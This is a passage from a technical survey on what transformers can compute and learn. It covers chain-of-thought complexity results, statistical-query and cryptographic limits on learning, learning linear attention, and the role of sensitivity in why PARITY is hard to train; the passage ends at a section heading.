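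Merrill and Sabharwal's transformers solve exactly the problems in P, the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, when they can write polynomially many intermediate steps. In one half of the proof, a transformer simulates a Turing machine, an abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, one cell at a time. The transformer writes one token for each step of the machine, recording the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. The transformer doesn't store the tape. To find the symbol in the machine's current cell, it adds up the recorded moves, finds the last time the machine was in that cell, and looks up what the machine wrote there.

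Attention computes averages, so it gives the machine's position h divided by the number of tokens so far, i. Position 3 becomes 0.3 after 10 tokens and 0.15 after 20. To compare positions computed after different numbers of tokens, Merrill and Sabharwal form the vector (h/i, 1/i, −h/i, −1/i) and apply layer normalization, which rescales it to length 1 and so removes i. Both examples then become (0.67, 0.22, −0.67, −0.22). The dot product of two such vectors is 1 only if the positions are the same. For positions 3 and 4 it is 0.997, and for positions 100 and 101 it is about 5 billionths less than 1. To tell such close scores apart, the proof relies on average-hard attention, which ignores everything below the top score. The proof also assumes that the number of bits grows with the logarithm of the total length, that a layer can normalize a chosen part of a vector, and that each token attends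 only to earlier tokens, not to itself.

The other half of the proof is simpler. A transformer that writes t tokens makes about n + t passes, and in each pass it compares one position with at most n + t others. An ordinary computer can do this in roughly (n + t)² operations, which is polynomial in n if t is.

A polynomial number of steps can still be a lot of text. For a directed graph described in n tokens, Merrill and Sabharwal's construction takes about n² steps to decide whether one point can be reached from another, so a 1,000-token description requires on the order of a million tokens. They consider a polynomial number of passes through a large model likely to be intractable in practice.

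Li and colleagues reach a similar result with softmax attention and a fixed number of bits per number. They show that a transformer can simulate any circuit with T gates in T steps, since each token can give the output of one gate. For example, PARITY on 8 bits takes seven exclusive-ors of four gates each, or 28 tokens. The vector for each position stores the type of the next gate and the location of that gate's inputs, and the vector's length grows with log n. Each input length therefore needs its own circuit and position vectors. The proof shows that suitable parameters exist for each length, whereas Merrill and Sabharwal's construction uses the same parameters at every length.

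### Unlimited steps and longer inputs

Pérez, Barceló and Marinkovic earlier proved that a transformer with no limit on its steps can simulate any Turing machine. They assumed average-hard attention, numbers of arbitrary precision, and position vectors that include the position i itself, which grows without bound.

Unlimited steps are not enough without such assumptions. *Encoder–Decoder Transformers* (Ahvonen, Heiman and colleagues, 2026) studies the original transformer design, in which a separate network reads the input. The models it covers use softmax attention, fixed-precision numbers and no position vectors. However long such a model writes, it can only count how often each token occurs in the input up to some fixed cap, so it cannot compute PARITY. Rounding causes the cap. For example, in a number format where 9 rounds to 8, adding 1 to 8 changes nothing. If the model never stops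 writing, its output eventually loops.

*Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) proves the result for softmax attention, with a guarantee about learning. The proof simulates a counter machine rather than a Turing machine. A counter machine has a few counters that it can raise, lower and compare with zero. It is as powerful as a Turing machine, and it suits softmax attention because softmax attention can count. The proof uses C-RASP, a small programming language based on counting earlier tokens. C-RASP programs can be compiled into transformers.

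C-RASP cannot express PARITY without a chain of thought, but with one it can do so in two rules. The program computes the number of ones minus twice the number of "subtract" tokens written so far. If the result is positive, it writes "subtract", and if it is zero, it writes "accept". For 10110100, which has four ones, it writes "subtract", "subtract", "accept". For a string with five ones, the result goes 5, 3, 1, −1, and then neither rule applies, so the program rejects the string.

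Counting loses the order of the tokens, and Jiang and colleagues show that C-RASP with a chain of thought cannot recognize palindromes. They solve this by adding a fixed term to the attention scores that depends on pairs of positions. The model writes filler tokens until the length of the text, written in binary, encodes where each letter occurs in the input. This takes about 1,600 tokens for the 8-bit string above and more than 2 × 10³⁰ for a 100-bit string. The theorem therefore establishes only what is computable in principle, and Jiang and colleagues leave efficiency to future work.

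The guarantee about learning concerns an idealized learner. For each length i, the learner receives the correct chains for all inputs of up to i tokens, cut off so that input and chain together are at most i tokens long. It then selects a transformer that reproduces these chains, using a criterion that favours small and simple networks. Jiang and colleagues prove that once i is large enough, the selected transformer is correct at every length. The theorem does not give the required i, and it assumes a perfect search, whereas real training uses gradient descent. It also assumes attention scores multiplied by log n and units whose output jumps from 0 to 1.

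The team trained transformers from scratch on five arithmetic tasks, such as recognizing primes, at lengths up to 100 and tested them at lengths up to 300. With numbers written as rows of identical letters, accuracy was at least 99.7%. With binary numbers, it was 100% if the model had the extra position term. Without the term, it was between 64% and 95% at the training lengths and below 1% at longer ones. These results support the prediction about position information, although the tasks were far simpler than simulating an arbitrary Turing machine.

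The assumptions behind the main results are as follows. Kolaitis and Sengupta list the result of Jiang and colleagues under logarithmic precision.

| Steps | Attention | Bits per number | Computable problems | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| about log n | softmax | fixed | only problems in AC0 | Li and colleagues |
| about log n | softmax | grow with log n | only problems in TC0 | Li and colleagues |
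| n + 1 | average-hard | grow with log n | all finite-automaton tasks | Merrill and Sabharwal |
| polynomial | average-hard | grow with log n | exactly P | Merrill and Sabharwal |
| polynomial | softmax | fixed, but vectors grow with log n | all problems with polynomial-size circuits | Li and colleagues |
| unlimited | average-hard | any number | everything a Turing machine can do | Pérez and colleagues |
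| unlimited | softmax, scores times log n | grow with log n | everything a Turing machine can do | Jiang and colleagues |

### How many steps a task needs

The constructions above show that a certain number of steps is enough, but a cleverer method might need fewer. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves minimum numbers of steps for a range of algorithmic problems, and these match the best known methods up to logarithmic factors. The work starts from the observation that transformers seem in practice to need written steps even for PARITY and multiplication. Both problems are in TC0, so the circuit bounds don't rule out a transformer solving them in a single pass.

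*Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) proves its bounds by assuming that the later part of the text receives only a fixed number of bits about the earlier part and can attend to only a fixed number of its tokens. Under this restriction, the number of steps must grow at least in proportion to n for MAJORITY (deciding whether most bits are ones) and for finding three numbers in a list whose sum is a multiple of n². For deciding whether a path exists in a graph with m edges, it must grow in proportion to m. The proof constructs pairs of inputs that have different answers but that the model cannot distinguish, because decoy tokens take up the limited number of tokens it can attend to. If the chain is too short, the model writes the same chain for both inputs and gets one wrong.

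These minimums depend heavily on the restrictions. A softmax transformer with logarithmic precision needs no written steps for MAJORITY, since it can average the bits and check whether the result exceeds one half. The restricted model cannot do this because the count needs more bits as n grows (a count up to 1,000 takes 10 bits). Similarly, hard attention cannot compute PARITY in a single pass, but Chiang and Cholak's softmax network can. Such a bound applies to a real language model only to the extent that the model cannot pass on exact counts. Altabaa and colleagues' majority tests suggest that some pretrained models have this limitation.

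### Growing depth and blank tokens

A looped transformer runs its layers repeatedly, feeding the vectors from the top layer back into the first instead of writing tokens. This can pass on far more information each time. In Llama-3.1-8B, one vector holds 4,096 16-bit numbers, or 65,536 bits, compared with about 17 bits for a token. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) reports that looped transformers can do any deterministic computation that a chain of thought can do in the same number of rounds, and that Merrill and Sabharwal proved them strictly stronger when the number of rounds is logarithmic.

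Extra depth helps with the cups because each layer can double the number of shuffles combined, so about log₂ n layers are enough for n shuffles. A transformer that writes a chain of only log n tokens stays in TC0 and probably fails on long lists. Depth that grows with log n can therefore replace a chain of n tokens here, but probably not every chain of polynomial length, because theorists believe that some problems in P can't be sped up this much by working in parallel.

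Unlike written intermediate steps, blank tokens, also called padding, add parallel capacity but no serial steps. They give the model more positions to compute with, but every position still passes through the same fixed number of layers. If the amount of padding is polynomial, the proof that places transformers in TC0 still applies. In 2025 Merrill and Sabharwal proved that average-hard transformers with polynomial padding can compute everything in TC0.

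Li and colleagues use the difference to explain why, in an earlier experiment, language models that wrote a row of dots before answering did no better than models that answered immediately. A dot carries no intermediate result back to the first layer. This explanation is incomplete, because the dots add parallel capacity that the models may not have learned to use.

### Outputs that no prompt can produce

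In *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?*, Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2026) present a limit that they say holds even with unlimited context and computing time. The machine-learning conference ICML has a page for *The Expressivity Limits of Transformers*, whose abstract gives the same three results in nearly the same words. This is almost certainly the same paper under another title, so the two should not count as separate evidence.

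The argument counts prompts. Suppose a prompt consists of m vectors of d numbers each, every number lies between −r and r, and the model cannot distinguish numbers closer together than ε. It can then tell apart at most (1 + 2r/ε)^(dm) prompts. If the model always picks the likeliest token, each prompt leads to a single output. With a vocabulary of V tokens there are Vⁿ possible outputs of length n, so some of them are out of reach once

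n > m · d ln(1 + 2r/ε) / ln V

For Pythia-160M, a small open model, d = 768, V = 50,304, r is about 64 and ε is 1/1,024. The right side is then about 836 tokens for each prompt vector. Beyond that length, each further token divides the upper bound on the reachable share of outputs by about 50,000. Random sampling can still produce an unreachable sequence, but with a probability of at most 50%.

To test the formula, Meyer and colleagues froze several models and used optimization to search for one to five vectors that would make a model output a given text. The success rate stayed high up to a certain text length, then dropped sharply. This length grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of vectors. For Pythia-160M, it was about 90 tokens per vector, a ninth of the theoretical maximum. After refinements to the formula, the theoretical maximum was about 5 to 11 times the measured length,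 depending on the model. Part of this gap may exist because the search can miss vectors that would have worked.

The search could choose any vectors, but a user's prompt consists of tokens. There are only V^m prompts of m tokens, so any deterministic program can produce at most V^m different outputs from them. This simpler limit is stricter than the formula. Neither limit rules out copying, because a prompt that contains the text to be copied is at least as long as the output.

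For copying, the paper relies on another theorem, which covers prompts of every length. It treats a prompt as a distribution of vectors and assumes that the model cannot distinguish distributions that are close enough. Changing one token in a very long prompt hardly changes the distribution, so under this assumption the model cannot distinguish the two prompts once they are long enough. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction violates the assumption and can copy strings of any length. Even if the assumption holds, the formula with Pythia-160M's radius and numerical precision gives a critical length that takes about 4,000 digits to write.

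In the copying test, the researchers trained models on random strings of up to 50 tokens and then tested them on longer ones. Accuracy stayed near 100% at first, then collapsed at a length that differed between models. The researchers interpret the collapse as the predicted limit, but the theorem gives no reason to expect failure at such lengths. A failure to generalize beyond the training lengths explains the result at least as easily.

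### Limits on a model that reasons at length

Most of the impossibility results in the previous section apply only to a single pass. Computing PARITY, composing permutations, evaluating logical formulas, solving linear equations and finding the birthplace of Sam's mother all take polynomial time, so under Merrill and Sabharwal's assumptions, a transformer with polynomially many steps can do them all at every input length. Applying one of the single-pass results to a model that reasons before it answers requires a further premise, such as a limit on the number of steps.

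Hahn's result about fading confidence also applies to transformers that write out intermediate steps, because it holds for each pass in the chain. With softmax attention and bounded scores, randomly sampling each token of the running answer for PARITY on an extremely long string would be close to a coin toss. Merrill and Sabharwal avoid this by assuming average-hard attention, and Jiang and colleagues by multiplying the scores by log n.

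Limits on total computation also remain. Since t steps amount to roughly (n + t)² operations, a polynomial number of steps cannot determine who wins from every position in chess on an n × n board, which provably takes exponential time. Even unlimited steps cannot decide whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. These limits apply to every computer, not just transformers. For a model that reasons at length, the limits specific to transformers mostly concern how many steps a task takes and how precise the model's numbers must be. Merrill and Sabharwal say their constructions do not show whether training finds parameters that make good use of the steps.

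## Proofs about learning from examples with any model

The proofs in the last two sections set a transformer's parameters by hand. In practice a program has to find them from examples, and learning theory studies how many examples and how much computing time this takes. Much of the theory applies to any algorithm that takes in labelled examples and returns a predictor, whatever the model's architecture.

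### Probably approximately correct learning

Leslie Valiant's 1984 PAC standard requires a learner's error on new inputs to be at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. A target function from a class H labels the examples. Kearns's *Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning from Statistical Queries* defines H as efficiently learnable if one algorithm meets the standard for every target in H, every distribution D of inputs, and every ε and δ between 0 and 1. The algorithm's running time must be bounded by a polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ, the input length and the size of the target's description.

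A class is efficiently learnable only if one efficient algorithm works for every target in the class and every distribution. A proof that a class is not efficiently learnable therefore shows only that every efficient algorithm fails for some target and some distribution. That target and distribution may differ between algorithms and may look nothing like real data.

If H is finite, a short calculation gives a sufficient number of examples. Call a function bad if its error is above ε. A bad function agrees with the target on one random example with probability less than 1 − ε, and on m independent examples with probability less than (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). H contains at most |H| bad functions, so the probability that any of them fits all m examples is at most |H|e^(−εm). This is no more than δ if

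m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

With that many examples, every function in H that fits them all is probably good, however the learner found it. The bound holds for every distribution.

In a hidden parity problem, someone secretly picks a subset of n input bits and labels a string 1 if it has an odd number of ones within the subset. PARITY is the case where the subset contains every bit. With 20 bits there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 subsets, and ln|H| is 13.86. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the bound is (13.86 + 3.00)/0.1 = 168.6, so 169 examples are enough. With 100 bits there are about 10³⁰ subsets, but the bound rises only to 724 examples.

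If the strings are uniformly random, 25 examples are enough for 20 bits. Any two different parities disagree on exactly half of all strings, so each example rules out about half of the remaining wrong subsets.

### Finding a parity from examples or from averages

The bound does not say how to find a function that fits. Trying every subset is feasible for 20 bits but hopeless for 100. Gaussian elimination, the school method for solving simultaneous equations, is much faster. Let s_i be 1 if bit i is in the hidden subset and 0 otherwise. Each example then gives one equation in which sums count modulo 2. Suppose that with three bits, the examples are 110 with label 1, 011 with label 1, and 111 with label 0:

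- s_1 + s_2 = 1
- s_2 + s_3 = 1
- s_1 + s_2 + s_3 = 0

Adding the first and third equations gives s_3 = 1. The second equation then gives s_2 = 0, and the first gives s_1 = 1, so the subset is bits 1 and 3. For 724 examples of 100 bits, the method takes about 7 million single-bit operations, which a laptop does in well under a second.

Elimination depends on exact individual examples, but many other learning methods use only averages over the data. Kearns's statistical-query model describes these methods. The learner names a yes-or-no property of a labelled input and a tolerance τ, and receives the probability that a random example has the property, correct to within τ. For instance, it can request the probability that the third bit and the label are both 1. It never sees an individual example. An efficient learner may make only polynomially many queries, and 1/τ may grow only polynomially,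 because estimating a probability to within τ takes about 1/τ² examples.

A learner can find out almost nothing about a hidden parity from averages. On uniformly random strings, the answer to the query about the third bit is 25% for every hidden subset except the empty one and the one that contains only bit 3. More generally, the true answer to any query is a baseline that is the same for all subsets, plus a deviation that depends on the hidden subset. Because parities are uncorrelated with one another, the squares of these deviations, summed over all 2ⁿ subsets, total at most 1/4. So at most 1/(4τ²) subsets have a deviation larger than τ. The baseline is an acceptable answer for all the others, so a learner that receives it can rule out at most that many subsets. With τ = 0.01, that is 2,500 subsets per query.

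| | 20 bits | 100 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Examples that are enough (ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05) | 169 | 724 |
| Bit operations for Gaussian elimination | about 70,000 | about 7 million |
| Queries needed with τ = 0.01 | at least 420 | at least 5 × 10²⁶ |

Smaller tolerances do not help. For a single query to rule out all the wrong subsets of 100 bits, τ would have to be about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶, and estimating an average that precisely takes about 5 × 10³⁰ examples.

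This lower bound covers all statistical-query algorithms, even those with unlimited computing time. It doesn't depend on any conjecture, and it holds even for the uniform distribution alone. But it concerns an unknown subset, so it doesn't make PARITY itself hard. *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model* quotes an older theorem that applies to other classes. If a class contains d functions that are almost uncorrelated, then either the number of queries or 1/τ must be at least ½d^(1/3). For 100-bit parities this bound is about 5 billion, which is much weaker than the result of the direct calculation, but the bound still grows exponentially with n.

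### What wrong labels change

Kearns introduced statistical queries to study noise. Suppose each label is wrong with probability η, independently of the others. A learner can still estimate averages accurately by correcting for a known error rate. Kearns proved that any class efficiently learnable from statistical queries is also efficiently learnable from noisy labels, for any η below one half. Almost every class that theorists knew how to learn efficiently was learnable from statistical queries, with the notable exception of parities.

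Noise hardly changes how many examples a parity requires. With η = 0.25, the correct subset disagrees with about 25% of the labels on random strings, and every wrong subset disagrees with about half. For 20 bits, 540 examples are enough to tell them apart. But noise ruins Gaussian elimination, which adds examples together. Blum and colleagues show that the sum of s noisy labels is correct with probability

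½ + ½(1 − 2η)^s

For η = 0.25 and s = 20, this is 50.00005%. The method would need around a trillion repetitions to detect an advantage that small.

The algorithm of Blum and colleagues reduces the number of labels that have to be added. For 20 bits, it can draw 128 examples and split each string into four blocks of five bits. It groups the examples that match in the last block and adds one member of each group to the others, which turns that block into zeros. It does the same for the third block and then the second. Each remaining string is the sum of eight original examples, and with a probability of about 63%, one of them is a 1 followed by 19 zeros. The sum of that string's eight labels gives a guess about whether bit 1 is in the hidden subset, and the guess is correct 50.2% of the time. Repeating the procedure a few hundred thousand times and taking a majority vote is enough to settle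 whether bit 1 is in the subset.

In general this takes 2^(O(n/log n)) examples and about as much time, which is only slightly better than exponential. *Strongly Refuting Semirandom Linear Systems in Subexponential Time*, from September 2026, still builds on the algorithm, as its proof overview explains. For parities that involve only roughly the first log n · log log n bits, the algorithm runs in polynomial time despite the noise, but no efficient statistical-query algorithm exists. Proving that a problem is hard for statistical-query algorithms therefore doesn't prove that it is hard for every method that tolerates noise.

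### When gradient descent is limited to averages

Each step of gradient descent computes, for every parameter, an average over a batch of examples. This looks like a statistical query, so one might expect gradient descent to fail on hidden parities whatever the network. Abbe, Kamath and colleagues (2021), in *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning*, show that the answer depends on the batch size b and on the precision ρ, the spacing of the values to which the program rounds each entry of the gradient. They prove two main results:

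- If bρ² is larger than a constant times the logarithm of the number of steps times the number of parameters, gradient descent can learn nothing that statistical queries can't. This holds for every network and every starting point.
- If bρ is below 1/8, then for every algorithm that learns from examples, some network exists on which gradient descent does almost as well, for every distribution. If the algorithm is efficient, the network has polynomial size.

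With ρ = 1/1,024, the first result applies only to batches of well over a million examples, and the second applies to batches of up to 127. Neither result covers the batch sizes in between.

The second result works because an average over few examples reveals exact counts. In a batch of 100, the share of examples with some property is a multiple of 1%, so an answer correct to within less than half a percentage point gives the exact count. The construction uses this to extract single examples. It counts how many examples in a batch start with 0 and how many with 1, and picks one of the two at random in proportion to the counts. It then draws a new batch, extends the chosen beginning by another bit, and continues until just one example in a batch matches. It reads the remaining bits of that example from the gradient. For 100-bit parities, the proof allows about 15 million batches to collect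 the 724 examples with an additional error of at most 0.05. The rest of the network then runs the imitated algorithm, here Gaussian elimination, on the stored examples.

This refutes the general claim that gradient descent cannot learn parities, but it gives no reason to expect an ordinary network to learn them, because someone has to build the learning algorithm into the network's wiring and initial parameters before training starts. The first result seems closer to current practice, in which batches are large and precision is often low. However, Abbe and colleagues assume rounding errors of a fixed size, whereas floating-point errors in real training are proportional to the size of the number. Neither theorem shows what happens when an ordinary transformer trains on PARITY, which is the subject of the next section.

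Abbe and colleagues also warn against treating gradient descent as a search for the parameters with the lowest training error. Finding those parameters can be intractable. The problem is NP-hard even for a network with two hidden units and data labelled by such a network. A fast method for an NP-hard problem would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems that seem to have none. A large network, on the other hand, may have many parameter settings with zero training error, most of which do badly on new inputs. Gradient descent tends to reach particular ones, and these may generalize well.

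### VC dimension and no free lunch

The formula with ln|H| is useless for a class with infinitely many functions, so the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension replaces ln|H|. A class shatters a set of inputs if, for every way of labelling them with zeros and ones, some function in the class produces those labels. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. Parities of n bits have VC dimension n. They shatter the n strings that contain a single 1, because including or excluding a bit in the parity determines the label of the string with a 1 in that position. They cannot shatter n + 1 strings, because those have 2ⁿ⁺¹ labellings and there are only 2ⁿ parities.

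For a class of VC dimension d, a learner that returns a function fitting its examples needs at most on the order of (d ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ))/ε of them, whatever the target and distribution. Every learner needs on the order of d/ε examples for some target and some distribution. For common kinds of neural network, d is at least roughly the number of parameters. The first result therefore gives no guarantee for a network with a billion parameters and a million training examples. The second result implies that such a network, like any other learner for the same class, will fail on some task, though that task may not matter in practice.

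The "no free lunch" theorems drop the assumption that the target belongs to a known class. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two of them. David Wolpert's version averages over all possible targets. Suppose a learner has seen the labels of six of the eight 3-bit strings. The other two can be labeled in four ways, and averaged over the four, any prediction is right half the time. Every learner therefore has an average accuracy of 50% on inputs it has not seen.

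Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David's version is about a worst-case task for each learner, not an average. It applies to any learner trained on fewer than half of the possible inputs, which includes every learner when the inputs are 100-bit strings. For each such learner, there is a task on which its error is at least 1/8 with a probability of at least 1/7, although another learner would get everything right. The task's distribution and target are chosen after the learner is fixed.

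Both theorems are correct, and neither implies that a large network will fail on images or text. Wolpert's average gives equal weight to every labelling, and almost all labellings are indistinguishable from coin tosses. Goldblum and colleagues measure how random a labelling is by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string. At most about 2 in 10³⁰ strings of any given length have a program at least 100 bits shorter than the string. Real data are among these exceptions. The team used trained networks to compress the labels of several real datasets. For most of the datasets, the compressed labels, the network and the decompression program together took up far less space than the raw labels, which practically rules out that those labels were drawn uniformly at random.

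An experiment from 2017 had already shown that VC dimension cannot fully explain how well a network does on new data. Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained standard image networks on photographs with random labels. The networks fitted these labels almost perfectly, so the class of functions they can compute includes more or less every labelling of those photographs. Trained on the true labels, the same networks did well on new photographs. The class was the same size in both cases, so its size cannot explain why only the networks trained on true labels did well. The explanation has to involve the data and the functions that training tends to pick.

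One reply is to weight functions unequally. Before seeing the data, give each function h a weight P(h), with the weights adding up to at most 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, every h then satisfies

error on new inputs ≤ error on the m training examples + √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2m))

If all functions have the same weight, ln(1/P(h)) equals ln|H|. Giving simple functions more weight improves the bound for them. Take a network with a million 16-bit parameters and 50,000 training examples. If all settings of its 16 million bits have equal weight, the square root is about 10.5, which gives no information because an error rate can't exceed 1. If training finds a setting that compresses to 10,000 bits, and settings with shorter compressed lengths get correspondingly more weight, the square root is 0.26. The network's error on new inputs is then at most 26 percentage points above its training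 error, even though it has 20 times as many parameters as examples.

Experiments can test whether networks favour simple functions. Goldblum and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPT-3 gives higher probability to number sequences that short formulas generate, and that even untrained language models with random parameters do the same. They also converted tables of data, on subjects such as airline delays and clicks on advertisements, into images and used them to train networks designed for photographs. The tables have no spatial structure, but compression-based bounds still accounted for most of the networks' accuracy. This is good evidence against the idea that each domain requires its own learner.

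A simple function can still be hard to learn. A hidden parity on 100 bits has a very short program, which only needs a 100-bit list of which inputs to add modulo 2, but no efficient statistical-query algorithm can find it. If standard cryptographic assumptions hold, there are also functions with short programs that no efficient algorithm of any kind can learn.

### Functions that no efficient learner can predict

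*Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata* (Kearns and Valiant, 1994) turned codebreaking into a learning problem. In public-key cryptography, Alice publishes a method for encrypting messages and keeps secret a "trapdoor" that lets her decrypt them. Suppose she publishes the numbers 33 and 3. To send the message 4, Bob computes 4³ = 64, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 31. Alice's trapdoor is the number 7. She computes 31⁷, divides by 33 and gets the remainder 4. The RSA cryptosystem works this way, but with keys hundreds of digits long.

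An eavesdropper, Eve, can encrypt as many messages as she likes, since the method is public. Each one gives her a pair such as (31, 4), which is a correctly labelled example of the decryption function. If an efficient algorithm could learn decryption from such examples, Eve could use it to read Bob's messages. So if RSA is secure, no such algorithm exists. The decryption function is still simple in the sense that a small circuit containing Alice's trapdoor can compute it.

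Kearns and Valiant refine this until the circuit is very shallow. Decryption normally takes a long series of multiplications, which they shorten by including some powers of the encrypted message in the input. In the example, Eve's input would contain the remainders of 31, 31² and 31⁴, which are 31, 4 and 16. Multiplying these gives 1,984, and the remainder is again 4. A circuit of fixed depth with threshold gates can do this last multiplication, and Kearns and Valiant describe such circuits as simplified neural networks. The same circuits define TC0, the class that contains everything a log-precision transformer can compute in a single pass.

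The theorem covers all learning algorithms and predictors that run in polynomial time, so the learner may return a transformer, a decision tree or any other such program. If it is hard to break RSA, to factor certain large numbers or to recognize squares in modular arithmetic, then no efficient algorithm can learn polynomial-size threshold circuits of fixed depth for every target and distribution, even if it only has to do slightly better than guessing. Changing the architecture cannot help, because the limit comes from the time needed to extract the function from examples. The universality of gradient descent cannot help either, because it only means that gradient descent can simulate any efficient learning algorithm, and under these assumptions none exists for this problem.

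Under the same assumptions, *When Won't Membership Queries Help?* rules out even efficient learners that can ask for the correct label of any input they choose. Hidden parities, however, become trivial to learn this way, because the labels of the n strings with a single 1 reveal the whole subset.

Unlike the result on statistical queries, these theorems are conditional on cryptographic assumptions, which can fail. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, describes a new quantum attack on one family of newer systems, though the attack is too slow to be practical. The theorems are also worst-case results about a class of targets. Cryptographers design their functions to hide every statistical pattern, whereas language and images are full of such patterns. The theorems therefore do not show that any particular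 natural task is unlearnable, which matters for a later claim that human-like AI cannot be learned.

The argument for hardness also depends on Eve seeing only inputs and answers. If each example included the result at every gate of Alice's circuit, a learner could work out the gates one at a time.

### A layer of attention that is easy to learn

Some simplified transformers are provably learnable. *Learning Linear Attention in Polynomial Time* (2024) studies a single layer of attention without softmax. For an input of n vectors z_1, …, z_n, each with d numbers, and heads with parameter matrices V_h and Q_h, the output at the last position is

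V_1 Z Zᵀ Q_1 z_n + V_2 Z Zᵀ Q_2 z_n + …

where Z is the matrix with columns z_1 to z_n. The difficulty for ordinary training is that the parameters in V_h and Q_h multiply one another, so changing both at once can raise the error even if each change alone would lower it.

The algorithm avoids this by treating the products as the unknowns. If d = 1, every head has just two parameters, v and q, and the output is (v_1 q_1 + v_2 q_2 + …)(z_1² + … + z_n²)z_n. Only the sum in the first bracket matters. If we call it w, the task is to fit a straight line through the origin, which least squares solves exactly. For larger d, the unknowns form a d² × d² matrix. The algorithm fits this matrix by least squares and then uses a standard factorization to split it back into at most d² heads.

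One algorithm is guaranteed to work for all distributions. With probability at least 1 − δ, its average squared error is within ε of the best that a linear-attention layer with any number of heads could achieve. This holds even if no such layer generated the data. The number of examples grows in proportion to (d⁴ + log(1/δ))/ε, and the running time is also polynomial. A polynomial-time algorithm can still be impractical, however. For vectors of 4,096 numbers, as in Llama-3.1-8B, d⁴ is about 2.8 × 10¹⁴, and the resulting layer could have almost 17 million heads.

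This algorithm is not gradient descent, so the theorem does not show that normal training would succeed. But in the paper's experiments, gradient descent on data from a one-layer linear-attention network matched the algorithm when the trained network had extra heads. Extra layers did not consistently help.

The paper also provides a test for whether a dataset determines the function. If some linear-attention layer fits the data exactly and a certain matrix computed from the inputs has full rank, then every layer that does so gives the same output on every input, including inputs longer than any in the data. With d = 1, a single example with z_n ≠ 0 is enough, because it fixes w. This result is stronger than the usual PAC guarantee, which covers only new inputs from the training distribution.

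*Learning Linear Attention in Polynomial Time* also shows that a linear-attention layer, run repeatedly on its own output, can simulate any Turing machine up to a fixed size and number of steps, and that the algorithm can learn to do so. The vectors must grow with the length of the computation. This result is compatible with Kearns and Valiant's, even though a Turing machine can decrypt RSA messages, because the input includes the machine's program, which for decryption would contain the trapdoor, and the training data include every step of the computation. The learner therefore doesn't have to infer a hidden program from inputs and answers alone, as Eve would.

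## Proofs about training transformers by gradient descent

Gradient descent usually fails to find the parameters that let a transformer compute PARITY. To explain this failure, theorists have looked for properties that make a function hard to learn this way. The best studied is how strongly the function's output depends on individual input bits.

### Sensitivity

A function's sensitivity at a string is the number of single-bit flips that would change the correct answer. Its average sensitivity at length n is the mean over all 2ⁿ strings.

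Changing any bit changes the value of PARITY, so its sensitivity is n at every string. FIRST, the function that copies the first bit, has sensitivity 1 at every string. The sensitivity of MAJORITY depends on the string. The string 11100 has sensitivity 3, because changing any of its ones gives the zeros a majority, whereas 11110 has sensitivity 0. Of the 32 strings of five bits, the 20 with two or three ones have sensitivity 3 and the other 12 have sensitivity 0, so the average is 60/32, or 1.875.

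| Function | Average, 5 bits | Average, 101 bits | Growth with n | Strings with sensitivity 0, 101 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PARITY | 5 | 101 | n | none |
| MAJORITY | 1.875 | about 8 | √n | about 84% |
| FIRST | 1 | 1 | none | none |

### Why sensitive transformers are fragile

Transformers struggle with PARITY but learn FIRST easily. Hahn's early result, that one bit's effect on the output shrinks in proportion to 1/n, doesn't explain this difference, because it would make FIRST just as hard as PARITY. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) uses average sensitivity to distinguish them.

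Their argument starts from layer normalization, which magnifies small differences when a vector's entries are nearly equal. Define the blowup on a string as the product, over all layers, of one plus the largest such magnification. For a transformer with H heads per layer,

C × (average of blowup²) ≥ (average sensitivity) / √(n log n) − H/n

where C grows with the size of the parameters. For PARITY, the first term on the right is √(n / log n), which rises from about 4.7 at n = 100 to 33 at n = 10,000. Either the parameters or the blowup must therefore grow with the input. For MAJORITY and FIRST the right side stays below 1, so the inequality requires no growth.

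A large blowup needs a vector with almost equal entries, so a small random change to the parameters moves the entries apart and removes most of the magnification. Hahn and Rofin use this to prove a theorem about the loss. If a transformer computes PARITY with outputs of −1 and +1, and its parameters are shifted by a fixed distance in a random direction, the mean squared change in the output is close to 1 or more for long enough inputs, however small the distance. This holds provided the vectors have many entries compared with the number of layers. The change would be 1 if every output became 0, halfway between the two answers. The solution is therefore a very sharp minimum of the loss when inputs are long.

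Plain gradient descent cannot settle in a minimum that is too narrow for its step size. If the loss near a minimum is λx²/2, where λ is the curvature, a step of size η takes x to (1 − ηλ)x, which is farther from the minimum when λ is greater than 2/η. With η = 0.001, the limit is a curvature of 2,000. The curvature around a PARITY solution grows without limit as the inputs get longer.

Hahn and Rofin's theorem describes the shape of the loss, not the path that training takes through it, so it does not prove that training fails. It applies only to encoders and only in the limit of long inputs. In their experiments, some runs learned PARITY at fixed lengths of up to 30 bits, which the theorem allows. More data would not remove the fragility, which comes from the architecture, but a different objective can avoid it. If the model has to write a running answer for PARITY, the sensitivity of each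 new token stays at 2 however long the string is.

### How much of parameter space computes a function

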